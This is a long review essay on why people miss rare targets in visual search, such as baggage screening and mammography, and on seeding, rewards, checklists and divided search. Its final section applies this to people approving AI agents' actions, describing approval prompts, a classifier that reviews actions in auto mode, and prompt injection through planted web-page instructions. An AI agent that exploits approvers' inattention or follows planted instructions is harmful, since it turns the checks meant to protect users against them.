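A person who has just found a bottle may start looking for more bottles. Adamo and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Biggs and three other researchers that tested this with data from Airport Scanner, the game in which ultra-rare items were hard to find. About 6% of the bags in the data held two targets. The researchers used data only from players who had reached the game's highest level, which took at least 618 searches.

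Players were 19 percentage points less likely to find an item after finding a different one than when that item appeared alone. After finding an identical item, they were only 6.5 points less likely. Rare items tended to benefit more than common ones from an identical first find.

Resemblance helped even when the two items weren't identical. The loss was about 15 points when they had the same colour and 17 when they didn't, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers tried to control for meaning. Meaning mattered more than colour. Among items of the same colour, the loss was about 13 points when both were guns or gun-related, or both were explosives, and 19 when only the second belonged to that group. Players also found bullets more often after finding a gun than after finding something else of the same colour, even though bullets and guns have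 different shapes.

This makes the blade easier to miss in the bag that also holds the bottle, since the two have little in common in appearance or purpose. However, a screener who has found a detonator may be better prepared to find the rest of the bomb.

Adamo and colleagues propose that the found target temporarily becomes the searcher's template. It would then draw attention to similar objects and take up memory needed to recognise different ones. If so, people should get better at finding dissimilar targets as the first one fades from memory. The theory would explain much of the evidence, but Adamo and colleagues call it largely untested.

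### A bias in the usual measure

The loss for identical items may not be real. Suppose players find any given pistol 92% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. In bags with two pistols, they will find both 84.6% of the time (0.92 × 0.92) and just one 14.7% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). So when they find at least one, they find the other 85% of the time (84.6 / 99.3). That is seven points below 92%, about the size of the loss in the game, without any interference.

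People tend to find whichever target is easier in that display first, so the second target is harder than average. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out how many second targets people should find if finding the first had no effect. When they applied this correction to two of their own data sets, the modest effects were no longer statistically significant.

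The bias also affects pairs of different items, so it probably can't explain the whole 13-point gap between identical and different items in Airport Scanner. It also doesn't explain the missed faces in the forest. After correcting for the bias, people should have found about 55% of the hard faces after finding an easy one, but they found 46%.

The size of the effect also depends on how well people find single targets. *Great expectations* compared two groups whose instructions led them to expect either few or many targets. The groups were about equally likely to find both targets (56% and 53% of the time), but their measures of subsequent search misses differed, presumably because one group was better at finding single targets.

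### A search without interference

In the third experiment of *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill allowed two targets to appear together in their mixed hybrid search, in which people look for exact pictures and for any member of certain categories. Earlier versions of the task had not allowed this, although real searches can involve two targets, as when a patient with pneumonia also has a broken rib. Twelve people each searched 1,800 displays of 4, 8 or 12 photographs. They clicked on every target they found and then on a box to say they had finished. Exact pictures made up 80% of the targets and category members 20%.

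When a target was alone, people missed 3.6% of the exact pictures and 36.6% of the categorical targets. They therefore found 96.4% and 63.4%. If finding one target has no effect on finding another, the chance of finding both is the product of the two rates:

0.964 × 0.634 = 0.611, or 61.1%

People found both targets in 61.6% of these displays. The published prediction is 61.4%, which the researchers probably calculated by multiplying the two rates for each person and then averaging the results.

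| Targets in the display | Share of trials | Both found, if independent | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact pictures | 16% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| One of each | 8% | 61.4% | 61.6% |
| Two categorical targets | 1% | 42.3% | 57% |

People missed the categorical target in 36.9% of displays that also held an exact picture, almost the same rate as when it appeared alone. If the exact picture had reduced detection of the other target by ten percentage points, as the easy face did in the forest, people would have found both targets only about 51% of the time (0.964 × 0.534). With 144 such displays per person, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed a drop that large, but they could have overlooked a drop of two or three points.

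When both targets were categorical, finding one seems to have made people *more* likely to find the other, the opposite of the usual effect. The researchers suggest that finding the first reminded people to look for such things. The comparison already accounts for some people being better than others, because the 42.3% is an average of predictions calculated separately for each person. Changes in alertness from one display to the next could also make people find both targets more often than predicted, but only very large changes would produce the whole difference. Each person saw only about 18 of these displays, which is another reason for caution.

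The reminder effect occurred when people searched for exact pictures, but not when they searched for categories. If radiology works the same way, finding pneumonia should neither help nor hinder a radiologist in finding an unrelated abnormality. Wolfe and his colleagues point out that hospitals could check this by reviewing existing cases.

### Why the results differ

Wolfe's experiment had several features that should produce interference. One type of target was four times as common as the other and much easier to find, and the two types looked different. An imbalance in frequency and difficulty therefore can't be enough to make people miss the second target.

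Wolfe's observers also probably didn't keep searching just because they expected more targets. In their experiment, 40% of the displays with an exact picture also held another target, but the share was not much lower in the forest experiment, where a third of the scenes with an easy face also held a hard one. Expectations may matter more in Airport Scanner, where only about one in eight bags with a target held a second one.

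A more promising difference is how hard it is to know when the search is complete. Wolfe's displays held at most twelve separate photographs of familiar objects, and a person could check them all fairly quickly. The forest faces blended into the background, so people could never be sure they had looked everywhere and had to decide whether to go on after finding one. Similarly, Fleck's observers had to examine each shape closely to tell a T from a near-T. When Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010) had people look for tools and bottles that were easy to tell from the distractors, accuracy was no worse with two targets than with one.

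Time pressure may add to the problem, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for it to occur. The untrained people in the forest experiment used only about 19 of the 30 minutes they had to search 60 scenes. These comparisons aren't decisive, because the experiments differed in many ways, but they suggest that interference is most likely when targets are hard to recognise and the search has no obvious end, as in many X-ray images.

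### A missed target beside a found one

When people find one target and miss another in the same display, finding the first did not necessarily cause them to miss the second. Out of 1,000 displays in Wolfe's experiment, 90 would hold only a categorical target, and people would miss about 33 of these. Another 80 would hold both a categorical target and an exact picture, and people would miss the categorical target in about 30. In 28 of those 30, they would have found the exact picture. Someone who reviewed only those 28 cases might blame the exact picture, but people missed about the same share of categorical targets when no exact picture was present.

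The effect of subsequent search misses on a rare category also depends on how often its members appear with other targets. If 5% of bags contain a forbidden bottle, and bottles and blades occur independently, only one blade in twenty will be in a bag with a bottle. Even if finding the bottle raised the miss rate for those blades by 20 percentage points, the miss rate for all blades would rise by just one point. The increase would be much larger where targets tend to occur together, as broken bones do after a car crash.

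## Inserted targets, feedback and rewards

People are more likely to find a target of a kind they see often, so screeners might miss less if they had more to find. The easiest way to arrange this would be to add something common and harmless to the list of prohibited items, which would break up the long runs of bags with no target. Wolfe's group tried this in their 2007 paper. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not reduce the miss rate for a gun that appeared on 1%. Frequent bottles may stop people from pressing "absent" out of habit, but people still have no reason to relax their criterion for guns, and the bottles probably draw attention to things that look like bottles.

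Chen and Howe report a better result when the frequent target belonged to the same category as the rare one. People looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven manipulations from the same 2007 paper and credits only one, bursts of frequent targets, with improving the detection of rare ones. Because the two summaries disagree about the tools, newer experiments are a better guide to how closely an added target has to match the rare one.

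### Threat image projection

Airports already add targets from the categories that matter. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a threat, such as a gun or an explosive, into the X-ray image of a traveller's real bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was not real. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require the system, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

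The projected gun is a seeded case, a known target added to the workflow to test or train the observer. The airport knows which bags contain a projected threat, so it can calculate a screener's miss rate on those bags and give her feedback that it can't give on ordinary bags.

It is less clear whether the system also helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Greater alertness might therefore explain the improvement just as well as a change in expectations. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many more harmless bags the screeners stopped. Other researchers have suggested that the benefit depends on which threats are in the image library, how often they appear and what feedback screeners get about the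 kinds they miss. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the performance data are classified.

### Bursts of frequent targets

The manipulation that worked in the 2007 paper concentrated the added targets in short bursts. People first practised on 300 simulated X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Chen and Howe report that the miss rate was no higher at 2% prevalence than in the bursts. People had kept using the more lenient criterion from the bursts on the other images, which reduced misses but increased false alarms, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same.

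That can still be worthwhile when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, but the bursts also take time. The researchers added 400 images with 200 targets to help people find just 20 targets in the 1,000 ordinary images.

Misleading feedback produces a similar trade-off without any extra images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which Schwark and three other researchers made targets seem more common by telling people they had missed one on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "absent". People then found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms. A real screening programme could hardly use false feedback, and Chen and Howe assumed that professional radiologists couldn't be deceived even about the purpose of added images. Becker and colleagues cite two studies that gave people accurate feedback,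 using an eye tracker to show them the parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This neither made their searches more thorough nor reduced the low-prevalence effect.

Bursts seem to have helped professionals more. In an experiment by Wolfe and others published in 2013, newly trained US airport screening officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that targets were scarce in every set except the fourth. The officers found them more reliably in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Chen and Howe add that the officers' criterion became more lenient but their d′ also rose, as it did when Evans and colleagues tried bursts with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

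Chen and Howe explain the difference by saying that bursts can improve sensitivity only in tasks where rarity has reduced it. This may be right, although the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable average effect of rarity on sensitivity. The officers may also have still been learning to recognise threats. They had had the most practice by the fifth set, which could explain part of the improvement.

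The benefit of a burst also wears off over a few dozen trials, according to Chen and Howe. The bursts in the 2007 experiment contained equal numbers of guns and knives, so the experiment couldn't show whether adding knives helps people find guns. The guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the ordinary images, which suggests that an inserted target doesn't have to be an exact copy of the real one.

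### How closely seeded cases must match

In four experiments published in 2026, Becker and colleagues tested how close the match has to be. They called their seeded displays "probe trials" and measured performance only on the ordinary trials.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 ordinary trials at 10% prevalence, and another with 50 extra trials added. Some students got the extra trials in a burst halfway through, with a T in half of them. Others got them scattered through the block, with a T in every one. After each extra trial, the students saw whether there had been a target and, if so, where.

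Both methods improved detection of ordinary Ts by about the same amount, with no measurable increase in false alarms. This result is useful for threat image projection because scattered targets interrupt screeners only briefly and can reveal when a screener's performance is slipping.

In the second experiment, people searched for Ts and Os, each present on 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probe trials contained each letter. The table gives each letter's improvement as the average change in its detection rate divided by the spread of changes across people. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

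| Probe trials with that letter | Improvement in finding it |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 (not reliably different from zero) |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

People got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probe trials, and the improvement for a letter that appeared ten times was only just statistically significant. So at least for targets as different as a T and an O, seeded cases have to resemble the rare target, and a few of them may not be enough.

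In the third experiment, where eye tracking showed people looking first at lookalikes of the more common letter, the probe trials raised the detection rate across both letters from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Neither the number of letters inspected nor the rate of identification errors changed reliably, so most of the benefit came from looking in better places. This is a real gain for the seeded target, not just a greater readiness to say "present".

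The false alarm rates alone would be weaker evidence of this. People made so few false alarms that Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate d′ or the criterion, and a T is so distinct from an L that even a much more lenient observer might rarely confuse them. Real threats are also less distinct than these letters, which the researchers designed to have no features in common. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prompt people to look for weapons in general, but nobody has tested this with probe trials.

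#### Do people need to know about the targets they missed?

The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit came from the feedback or from seeing the target more often. It included 81 people, 38 of whom got no feedback, so they couldn't tell the probe trials from the ordinary ones. One letter appeared on 40 of the 50 probe trials and the other on 10. Across both groups, detection of the more common probe letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the less common one rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a reliable change.

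Feedback did not reliably change how much probe trials helped, so Becker and colleagues concluded that probe trials work mainly by making targets seem more common. The feedback group found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but these figures include the block without probe trials, where neither group got feedback, so the groups may already have differed in ability.

The researchers still recommend feedback. People without it missed about 30% of the targets in the probe trials, and an unnoticed target can't make its category seem more common. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, the letter that appeared in only ten probe trials benefited only if people got feedback. That result is significant only in a one-sided test. Feedback would presumably matter most for the categories people find hardest. If screeners miss half of the seeded explosives and never learn of it,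 only the other half can make explosives seem more common.

### Catch trials instead of a second reader

Seeded cases take time that people could spend on real ones, so the fairest test compares seeding with another use of that time. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe proposed dropping the second reader and using the time saved for catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a tumour and come with feedback.

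The researchers tested the idea on untrained people, mostly students, with seven pairs as first readers and another twenty people as reviewers. In the first experiment, the readers looked for a faint T, standing for a malignant tumour, against a background of visual noise. A similar-looking L stood for a benign tumour. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a T, but about four in ten of all the images a reader saw were catch trials, which raised the overall prevalence to 44%. The researchers told the readers about the added targets and why they were there, as they would have to tell real radiologists.

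Chen and Howe put the odds at about 9 to 1 that the hit rate was higher with catch trials than with double reading. But the odds that the false alarm rate was also higher were 6 to 1, and the odds that sensitivity was higher were only about 3 to 1. The second experiment used more realistic tumours, which were pale discs with fuzzy edges among harmless discs with sharp edges. The hit rate again seemed to be higher with catch trials (9 to 1), but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and the odds that sensitivity had improved were slightly worse than even. At those rates, switching from double reading to catch trials would mean roughly 130 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women screened. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

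The catch trials may still have had an effect. One reader with catch trials probably got more hits than two readers without them, even though a second reader can catch what the first one misses. But the experiments can't isolate the effect of the catch trials, because the two procedures also differed in how many people saw each image. The odds are also rough, because there were only seven pairs of readers. Even so, the large rise in false alarms in the second experiment is hard to dismiss.

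The results also help explain why the probe trials with letters looked so successful. When targets are easy to tell from everything else, people can become more willing to report a target without making many more mistakes. The same change produces many false alarms when harmless things resemble the targets, as they often do in mammograms and X-rayed bags.

Seeding targets is harder when people search for many categories. Chen and Howe made a single kind of target common by using about 40% of the images. With the same number of seeded cases spread across ten categories, each category could appear on only about 4% of images. Seeding two or three categories heavily would probably help with those, but Becker's experiments give little reason to expect any benefit for the other seven or eight. An airport would have to decide which threats matter most before choosing the images for its library.

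### Paying more for rare targets

An employer could also reward people more for finding rare targets, without changing how often those targets appear. In the formula for the best threshold, making the penalty for a miss ten times larger offsets a category being about ten times rarer, so a sensible observer should respond to a reward much as they would to an increase in frequency.

The evidence is mixed on whether people take rewards into account when they search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Navalpakkam and others in which higher rewards for correct detections restored people's ability to find rare targets in a simple search. The most effective scheme took away more points for a miss than for a false alarm, and gave more for finding a target than for correctly answering "absent". A second experiment by the same group found that people combined value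 and frequency almost perfectly. But Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, got contradictory results. Most of these experiments used a single kind of target.

Veronica Hadjipanayi and two colleagues at the University of Bristol therefore ran four online experiments, recruiting 36 people for each. Each person searched for three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet or a backpack, chosen at random for that person. Every display contained eight objects, and half of the displays contained one target.

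In the first experiment, one object made up 70% of the targets, another 20% and the third 10%, so they appeared on 35%, 10% and 5% of all trials. The researchers told people these shares. People missed the 20% target more often than the 70% one, and the 10% target most often. They were also slower to find the rarer objects. So people didn't just favour one target and treat the other two alike.

In the second experiment, the three targets were equally common but worth 1, 2 or 7 points. Each point earned a ticket in a lottery for £25 prizes, and people scored only if they answered correctly within one second. They missed the 2-point target less often than the 1-point target, but they did not clearly miss the 7-point target less often than the 2-point one. The paper reports a p value below 0.001 for the difference between the 2-point and 7-point targets, but chance could easily produce a difference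 of the size it reports (a coefficient of −0.22 with a standard error of 0.20).

In the third experiment, the researchers combined the two and gave the most points for the rarest target. The fourth used the same frequencies and the same one-second deadline but paid 2 points for every target. The paper reports misses as log odds, which imply roughly these miss rates for a typical participant:

| Share of all targets | No points, no deadline | 2 points for every target | 1, 2 or 7 points, most for the rarest |
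|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | 27% | 21% |
| 10% | 7% | 43% | 32% |

Extra points for the rarest target narrowed the gap in miss rates between it and the most common one, but people still missed the rarest target about three times as often. Anyone who cared only about points should have treated the two about equally, because a target that appears on 10% of occasions and is worth 7 points brings in as many points overall as one that appears on 70% and is worth 1 point.

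Even the modest benefit is uncertain. The comparison between the third and fourth experiments was exploratory and used two separate groups of people. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.02), but the fall in misses of the rarest target, from 43% to 32%, apparently was not significant when tested alone (p = 0.13). The paper analyses misses and response times but not d′, so it is unclear whether the reward improved sensitivity or only made people more willing to say "present".

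The deadline seems to have mattered more than the reward. Miss rates were far higher in the experiments with points. The researchers attribute this to time pressure, since the one-second limit was slightly shorter than the typical response time in the first experiment. If they are right, extra points for the rarest target prevented less than a third of the added misses caused by the deadline. An employer who offers bonuses for speed as well as accuracy could easily end up with more missed targets.

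Time may also help explain why an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others turned out differently. In that task, each display held many targets of several kinds, and people collected as many as they liked before moving on. People preferred the rarest targets when those were the most valuable. They had no time limit, they lost points for targets they failed to collect, and more points meant the session ended sooner, an incentive that may have motivated them more than a lottery ticket. Any of these differences could be responsible.

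Hadjipanayi and her colleagues doubt that airports or hospitals could afford to pay such rewards routinely. Most screeners will also never come across a real bomb, so they would never earn a bonus for finding one. A reward scheme would have to pay for finding seeded cases instead. The researchers suggest using rewards during training, and cite evidence that objects people once earned money for finding continue to attract their attention after the payments stop.

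## Checklists, separate passes and divided search

Seeded cases and bonuses leave people free to search however they like. An employer could instead prescribe how they search, for example by making screeners answer a separate question about explosives for every bag. This requires no image library or budget for rewards, and it might keep screeners from overlooking a kind of target, however rare it is.

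Nartker and colleagues tried three procedures of this kind on mixed hybrid search, in which people look for exact pictures and for members of categories. In every version, 80% of the targets were exact pictures and 20% were category members.

### Reminders and a second question

The first procedure used the trials with a red box around one object as reminders. These came once every ten trials, and two-thirds of the boxed objects belonged to a target category. The researchers had some reason to hope this would help, because in the earlier experiment by Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, finding one categorical target seemed to help people find a second.

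People missed 30% of the categorical targets, with no reliable difference between the block with reminders and the blocks before and after it. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by about 5 to 1. The reminders also didn't help people who had just one picture and one category to remember.

People remembered their categories, since they recognised 98% of the categorical targets shown in a red box. They miss targets during the search, perhaps because they glance at a chair too briefly to register that it is furniture, and a reminder of what is on the list can't fix that.

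The probe trials that Becker and colleagues added to a search for letters did help, but most of the benefit came from looking in better places. People had to find those targets themselves, whereas a red box shows them where the target is. The reminders were also few, at about 20 marked targets per person, or about seven per category in the version with several categories. In Becker's experiments, even ten probe trials with a letter barely improved its detection. The small number of reminders can't be the whole explanation, though, because all 20 belonged to the same category in the single-category version.

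Next, Nartker and colleagues split the task into two questions. People first said whether any of their exact pictures was in the display. Then, with the same display still in view, they said whether it contained anything from their categories. They missed 35% of the categorical targets, no improvement on before, and 7% of the exact pictures, possibly slightly worse than before.

The response times show that people did little searching for the second question. They took just over two seconds to answer the first question and about one second to answer the second. When they answered "no", going from 4 objects to 12 added about 1.5 seconds to the first answer, but only 0.4 to 0.9 seconds to the second. When they correctly answered "yes" to the second question, the number of objects hardly affected their response time, presumably because they had already found the target during the first search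 and were waiting to report it. The misses show that people had not checked everything properly the first time, so such a quick second look was not justified.

The second question was also a low-prevalence search. The correct answer was "no" on nine displays out of ten, so people had little reason to take it seriously. They searched hardest for a categorical target when they had just found an exact picture. Those searches could not succeed because no display held two targets, but people didn't know that.

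### An answer for every target

Only the third procedure worked. Eleven people saw all six of their targets listed beside the display and had to click "yes" or "no" for each one before moving on. They missed about 18% of the categorical targets.

The improvement over the 30% and 35% from the other experiments may be partly because categorical targets were more common this time, appearing in 18% of displays instead of 10%. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill put categorical targets in 25% of displays, people without a checklist still missed 23% of them. But each of these experiments had only about a dozen people, so the size of the checklist's own effect is uncertain.

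Even with the checklist, people clicked "no" next to a category's name nearly one time in five when a member of that category was in plain view.

With the checklist, people took about 8.5 seconds per display, nearly three times as long as with two questions, partly because every display needed at least seven mouse clicks. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the manipulations that failed in the 2007 paper by Wolfe's group. But Nartker and colleagues can't rule this explanation out, because they had no comparison group that spent 8.5 seconds on each display without a list.

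They also report no false alarm rate for the checklist, which matters because each question is another chance to click "yes" by mistake. If people wrongly clicked "yes" on 1% of questions, a six-question checklist would produce a false alarm on about 6% of harmless displays.

Time would become a serious problem with a longer list. People worked down the list from the top, and each item added about 0.87 seconds. At that pace, checking for the 78 prohibited items in Airport Scanner would take about 68 seconds per bag, but real screeners spend three to five seconds. Radiologists have more time per image. Nartker and colleagues say a few extra seconds might be acceptable for a case that takes several minutes to read, but doubling or tripling the reading time would not be. They expect the actual increase to fall somewhere in between, and they expect clinicians to rebel against a form with a box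 for every possible incidental finding.

*A Little Bit of History Repeating* (Cain, Biggs and colleagues, 2014) lists a 2006 radiology study of checklists among the attempts that failed to eliminate subsequent search misses, the errors people make after finding a first target.

The order of the questions might also matter. Nartker's checklist always listed the exact pictures first, so people came to the rare categories last. In the experiment with two questions, too, the categories came second and got a cursory search. Some clinicians told the researchers that they look at an image with no particular task in mind before reading why another doctor requested it. Nartker and colleagues suggest a laboratory equivalent, asking about the categories first, but did not try it.

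### Searching the same image more than once

In *Advantages and disadvantages of sequential vs. simultaneous search*, Hong, Maheshwari and Wolfe (2024) asked untrained people to look for masses and calcifications, two possible signs of breast cancer, in simulated mammograms. People searched either for both at once or for one and then the other. In images with more than one target, separate searches cut subsequent search misses from 60% to 22%. In a second experiment, with three-dimensional images that people scrolled through, separate searches cut these misses from 67% to 32%. Separate searches took 20% longer in the first experiment and 28% longer in the second, and people spent the extra time on every image.

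Hong and colleagues describe images with two targets as rare and suggest that the usual method may be adequate for the rest. (Their own images must have been different, because if each sign appears independently in 60% of images, 36% of images contain both.)

That high frequency may be why the second search worked. Because 60% of images contained a target, a second search was usually worthwhile, whereas the answer to Nartker's second question was nearly always "no". If so, separate passes will help least with the rarest categories, because a second search for them will almost always find nothing.

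Cain and colleagues separated the searches in time. People looked for Ts among shapes that were nearly Ts. Whenever they clicked on a T, the display vanished. It came back three to five trials later without that T, and they searched it again as if it were new. This eliminated subsequent search misses among both university volunteers and officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. The researchers think this worked because a found target occupies memory until other displays clear it. Similarly, US airport officers who notice something in a bag remove the item and X-ray the bag again.

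However, a display came back only if the person had clicked on something. Anyone who overlooked a lone target and answered "absent" never saw that display again. The procedure can therefore help people find a blade that lies beside a water bottle, but not one that is the only prohibited item in the bag. Most rare targets will appear alone unless they tend to occur with common ones.

### One category per screener

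Two people can also divide the list between them. In an early experiment with coloured squares, Menneer and her collaborators found that two searches for one colour each were more efficient than one search for both. Menneer, Barrett and colleagues then argued in *Costs in searching for two targets* (2006) for dividing airport searches by type of target. Her proposal, as described in the University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons* (2015), is to replace the single screener at each checkpoint with two, one specialising in metal weapons and the other in explosives.

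The argument rests on the dual-target cost, which practice does not seem to remove. In the study the university describes, students searched more than 5,000 X-ray images. Everyone improved with practice, but those who searched for both kinds of threat still made more errors.

Adding a second screener need not double the working hours if specialists are faster. The result with coloured squares suggests that two narrow searches can be quicker than one broad one, although Hong's separate passes took 20 to 28% longer. If two people sharing a bag took the same total time as one person making two passes, working hours would rise by about a quarter. Colour guides the eye well in squares and in X-ray images of bags, but mammograms have no such colours, so dividing the search may be more efficient at airports than in breast screening.

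The proposal compares two specialists with one generalist, but an airport that can afford two screeners could also have both look for everything. Godwin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of these two arrangements. Their observers' d′ was 1.8 when they searched for both categories together, 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for explosives alone. Suppose that each specialist uses the midpoint between the two bell curves as a threshold, and that the airport stops a bag if either screener reports a threat. The generalists use whatever threshold stops the same share of harmless bags as the specialists do.

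| Two screeners | Harmless bags stopped | Metal weapons missed | Explosives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist in each | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Two generalists, misses independent | 24% | 7% | 7% |
| Two generalists, shared misses twice as common as chance | 24% | 13% | 13% |

Each generalist misses about 26% of threats. The two would rarely miss the same one if their errors were independent, but the errors probably aren't, because a threat that one person overlooks tends to be hard for the next person too. In the 2007 paper by Wolfe's group, having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets. So having the second person specialise is about as likely to help as to hurt, at least for threats this common.

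The evidence is even thinner for very rare categories. When Godwin's observers searched only for explosives, half the displays contained one. A real explosives specialist would clear one bag after another and might never see an explosive, and those are the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect.

Some evidence hints that a specialist would still do better than a generalist. In the 2005 experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed fewer of the rarest targets when they looked for one category than when they looked for several, although the experiments weren't designed for that comparison. Menneer, Donnelly and colleagues (2010) report in *High or low target prevalence increases the dual-target cost in visual search* that searching for two targets instead of one harms performance more when target prevalence is high or low. If the harm is greater when targets are rare,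 dividing the search should help more in those cases.

Specialising would also make seeding easier, because an explosives specialist needs only seeded explosives, whereas seeded cases spread over ten categories leave only a few for each. In a thesis on airport screening, Godwin (2009) recommended combining the two measures by adding more dummy items and giving each screener only one target to look for at a time. An airport can't hire a specialist for every item on a long list, but it could group items that look alike, such as guns and knives, which people can search for almost as if they were one category.

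### Picking the most suspicious object

Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, tested "similarity search", in which people pick the object most like the target in every display, even when no target is present, instead of deciding whether there is one. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, they found a strong low-prevalence effect under the usual instructions and no measurable effect with similarity search, although the displays were the same.

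This makes sense given how people miss rare targets. When "absent" isn't an available answer, people can't get into the habit of giving it. They also have to search enough to make a choice, and they don't need a threshold for deciding that something is a target.

An airport screener does have to make that decision, because the airport can't open every bag to inspect its most gun-like object. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* reports an experiment in which people clicked on the most T-like object in a display and then said whether it was a true T. They were less likely to accept a real T when Ts were rare. Similarly, people watching video clips of roads located hazards regardless of how common they were, but were less likely to say they would need to respond to a hazard when hazards were rare. Similarity search may therefore get people to look at the right object without making them more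 willing to report it.

Handing the chosen object to a second person might not help. In LaBerge and Tweedy's 1964 experiment, people saw only one coloured rectangle at a time and were still worse at responding to the rarer colour.

Both studies of similarity search seem to have used one kind of target at a time. With several categories, the instruction becomes ambiguous. If screeners pick the object most like anything on the list, they may usually pick something that resembles a knife, because they already attend more to lookalikes of the common target. They could instead make one pick for each category, but then longer lists would take more time, as they do with a checklist.

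### Four answers instead of two

In 2008, Rich and colleagues tried another change to how people responded. Every display contained a target, and people reported its orientation. They made more errors on the rarer target when there were two possible answers, but not when there were four. A plausible reason is that one key becomes the default more easily when there are two keys than when there are four.

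This is one of the few tests in which some targets were rarer than others and a change of procedure removed the difference in how often they were missed. But the targets differed only in orientation, so looking for the common ones would also have led people to the rare one. People also knew that there was always a target to find, which a screener never knows.

When some displays contain no target, adding response keys does not stop people from missing rare targets more often. Chan and Chan's students had one key for green bars and another for upright ones, and still missed more of whichever was rare. O'Donnell and Wyble's observers had four arrow keys and a spacebar, and still missed far more gas cans when the cans were rare.

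### What each procedure buys

| Procedure | Effect on misses | Extra work | Tested with unequal frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked reminders | None | One short trial in ten | Yes |
| Separate question for all categories | None | A second answer, about 1 second | Yes |
| Answer for every target | Categorical misses about 18%, against 30–35% with the first two procedures | 8.5 seconds per display in total | Yes |
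| Separate searches of one image | Subsequent search misses cut by half or more | 20–28% more time | No |
| Display returns after a find | Subsequent search misses eliminated | One more viewing after each find | No |
| One category per person | Higher d′ for each category | A second searcher | Only in the combined search |
| Similarity search | No measurable effect of rarity, until a yes-or-no decision follows | A choice in every display | No |
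| Four answers | Effect of rarity removed | None, but every display held a target | Yes |

False alarms are harder to compare. Similarity search can produce them only when people have to decide whether the object they chose is a target, and Cain and colleagues left trials with mistaken clicks out of their analysis. Godwin's experiment gives the clearest figures. People made fewer errors on target-free displays when they looked for metal weapons alone than when they looked for explosives too. Looking for explosives alone didn't reliably reduce these errors.

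Only the checklist has reduced misses of a rarer category in displays that might contain nothing. Longer checklists take more time, so a sensible compromise might be to ask separately about the two or three categories that are both rare and dangerous, and leave the rest to ordinary search. Asking about them all at once with "anything else?" would be faster, but that resembles the second question that Nartker's observers answered in about a second. A short list might also lead people to neglect categories that are not on it, so an experiment would have to measure misses for those too.

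## What this implies for people who approve AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment, and carries them out for its user. Many agents stop before a risky action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. This person, the approver, has a job much like a baggage screener's. The approver gives one answer, but the action could do harm in several ways. It might delete data, leak a password, spend money, give someone access they shouldn't have, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page the agent has read.

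Users of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, but approvers often have little information to judge them by. In commercial products, most prompts show just the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

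Fewer people now check every action. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a later version made auto mode the default on every plan. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

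### Kinds of harm and how common they are

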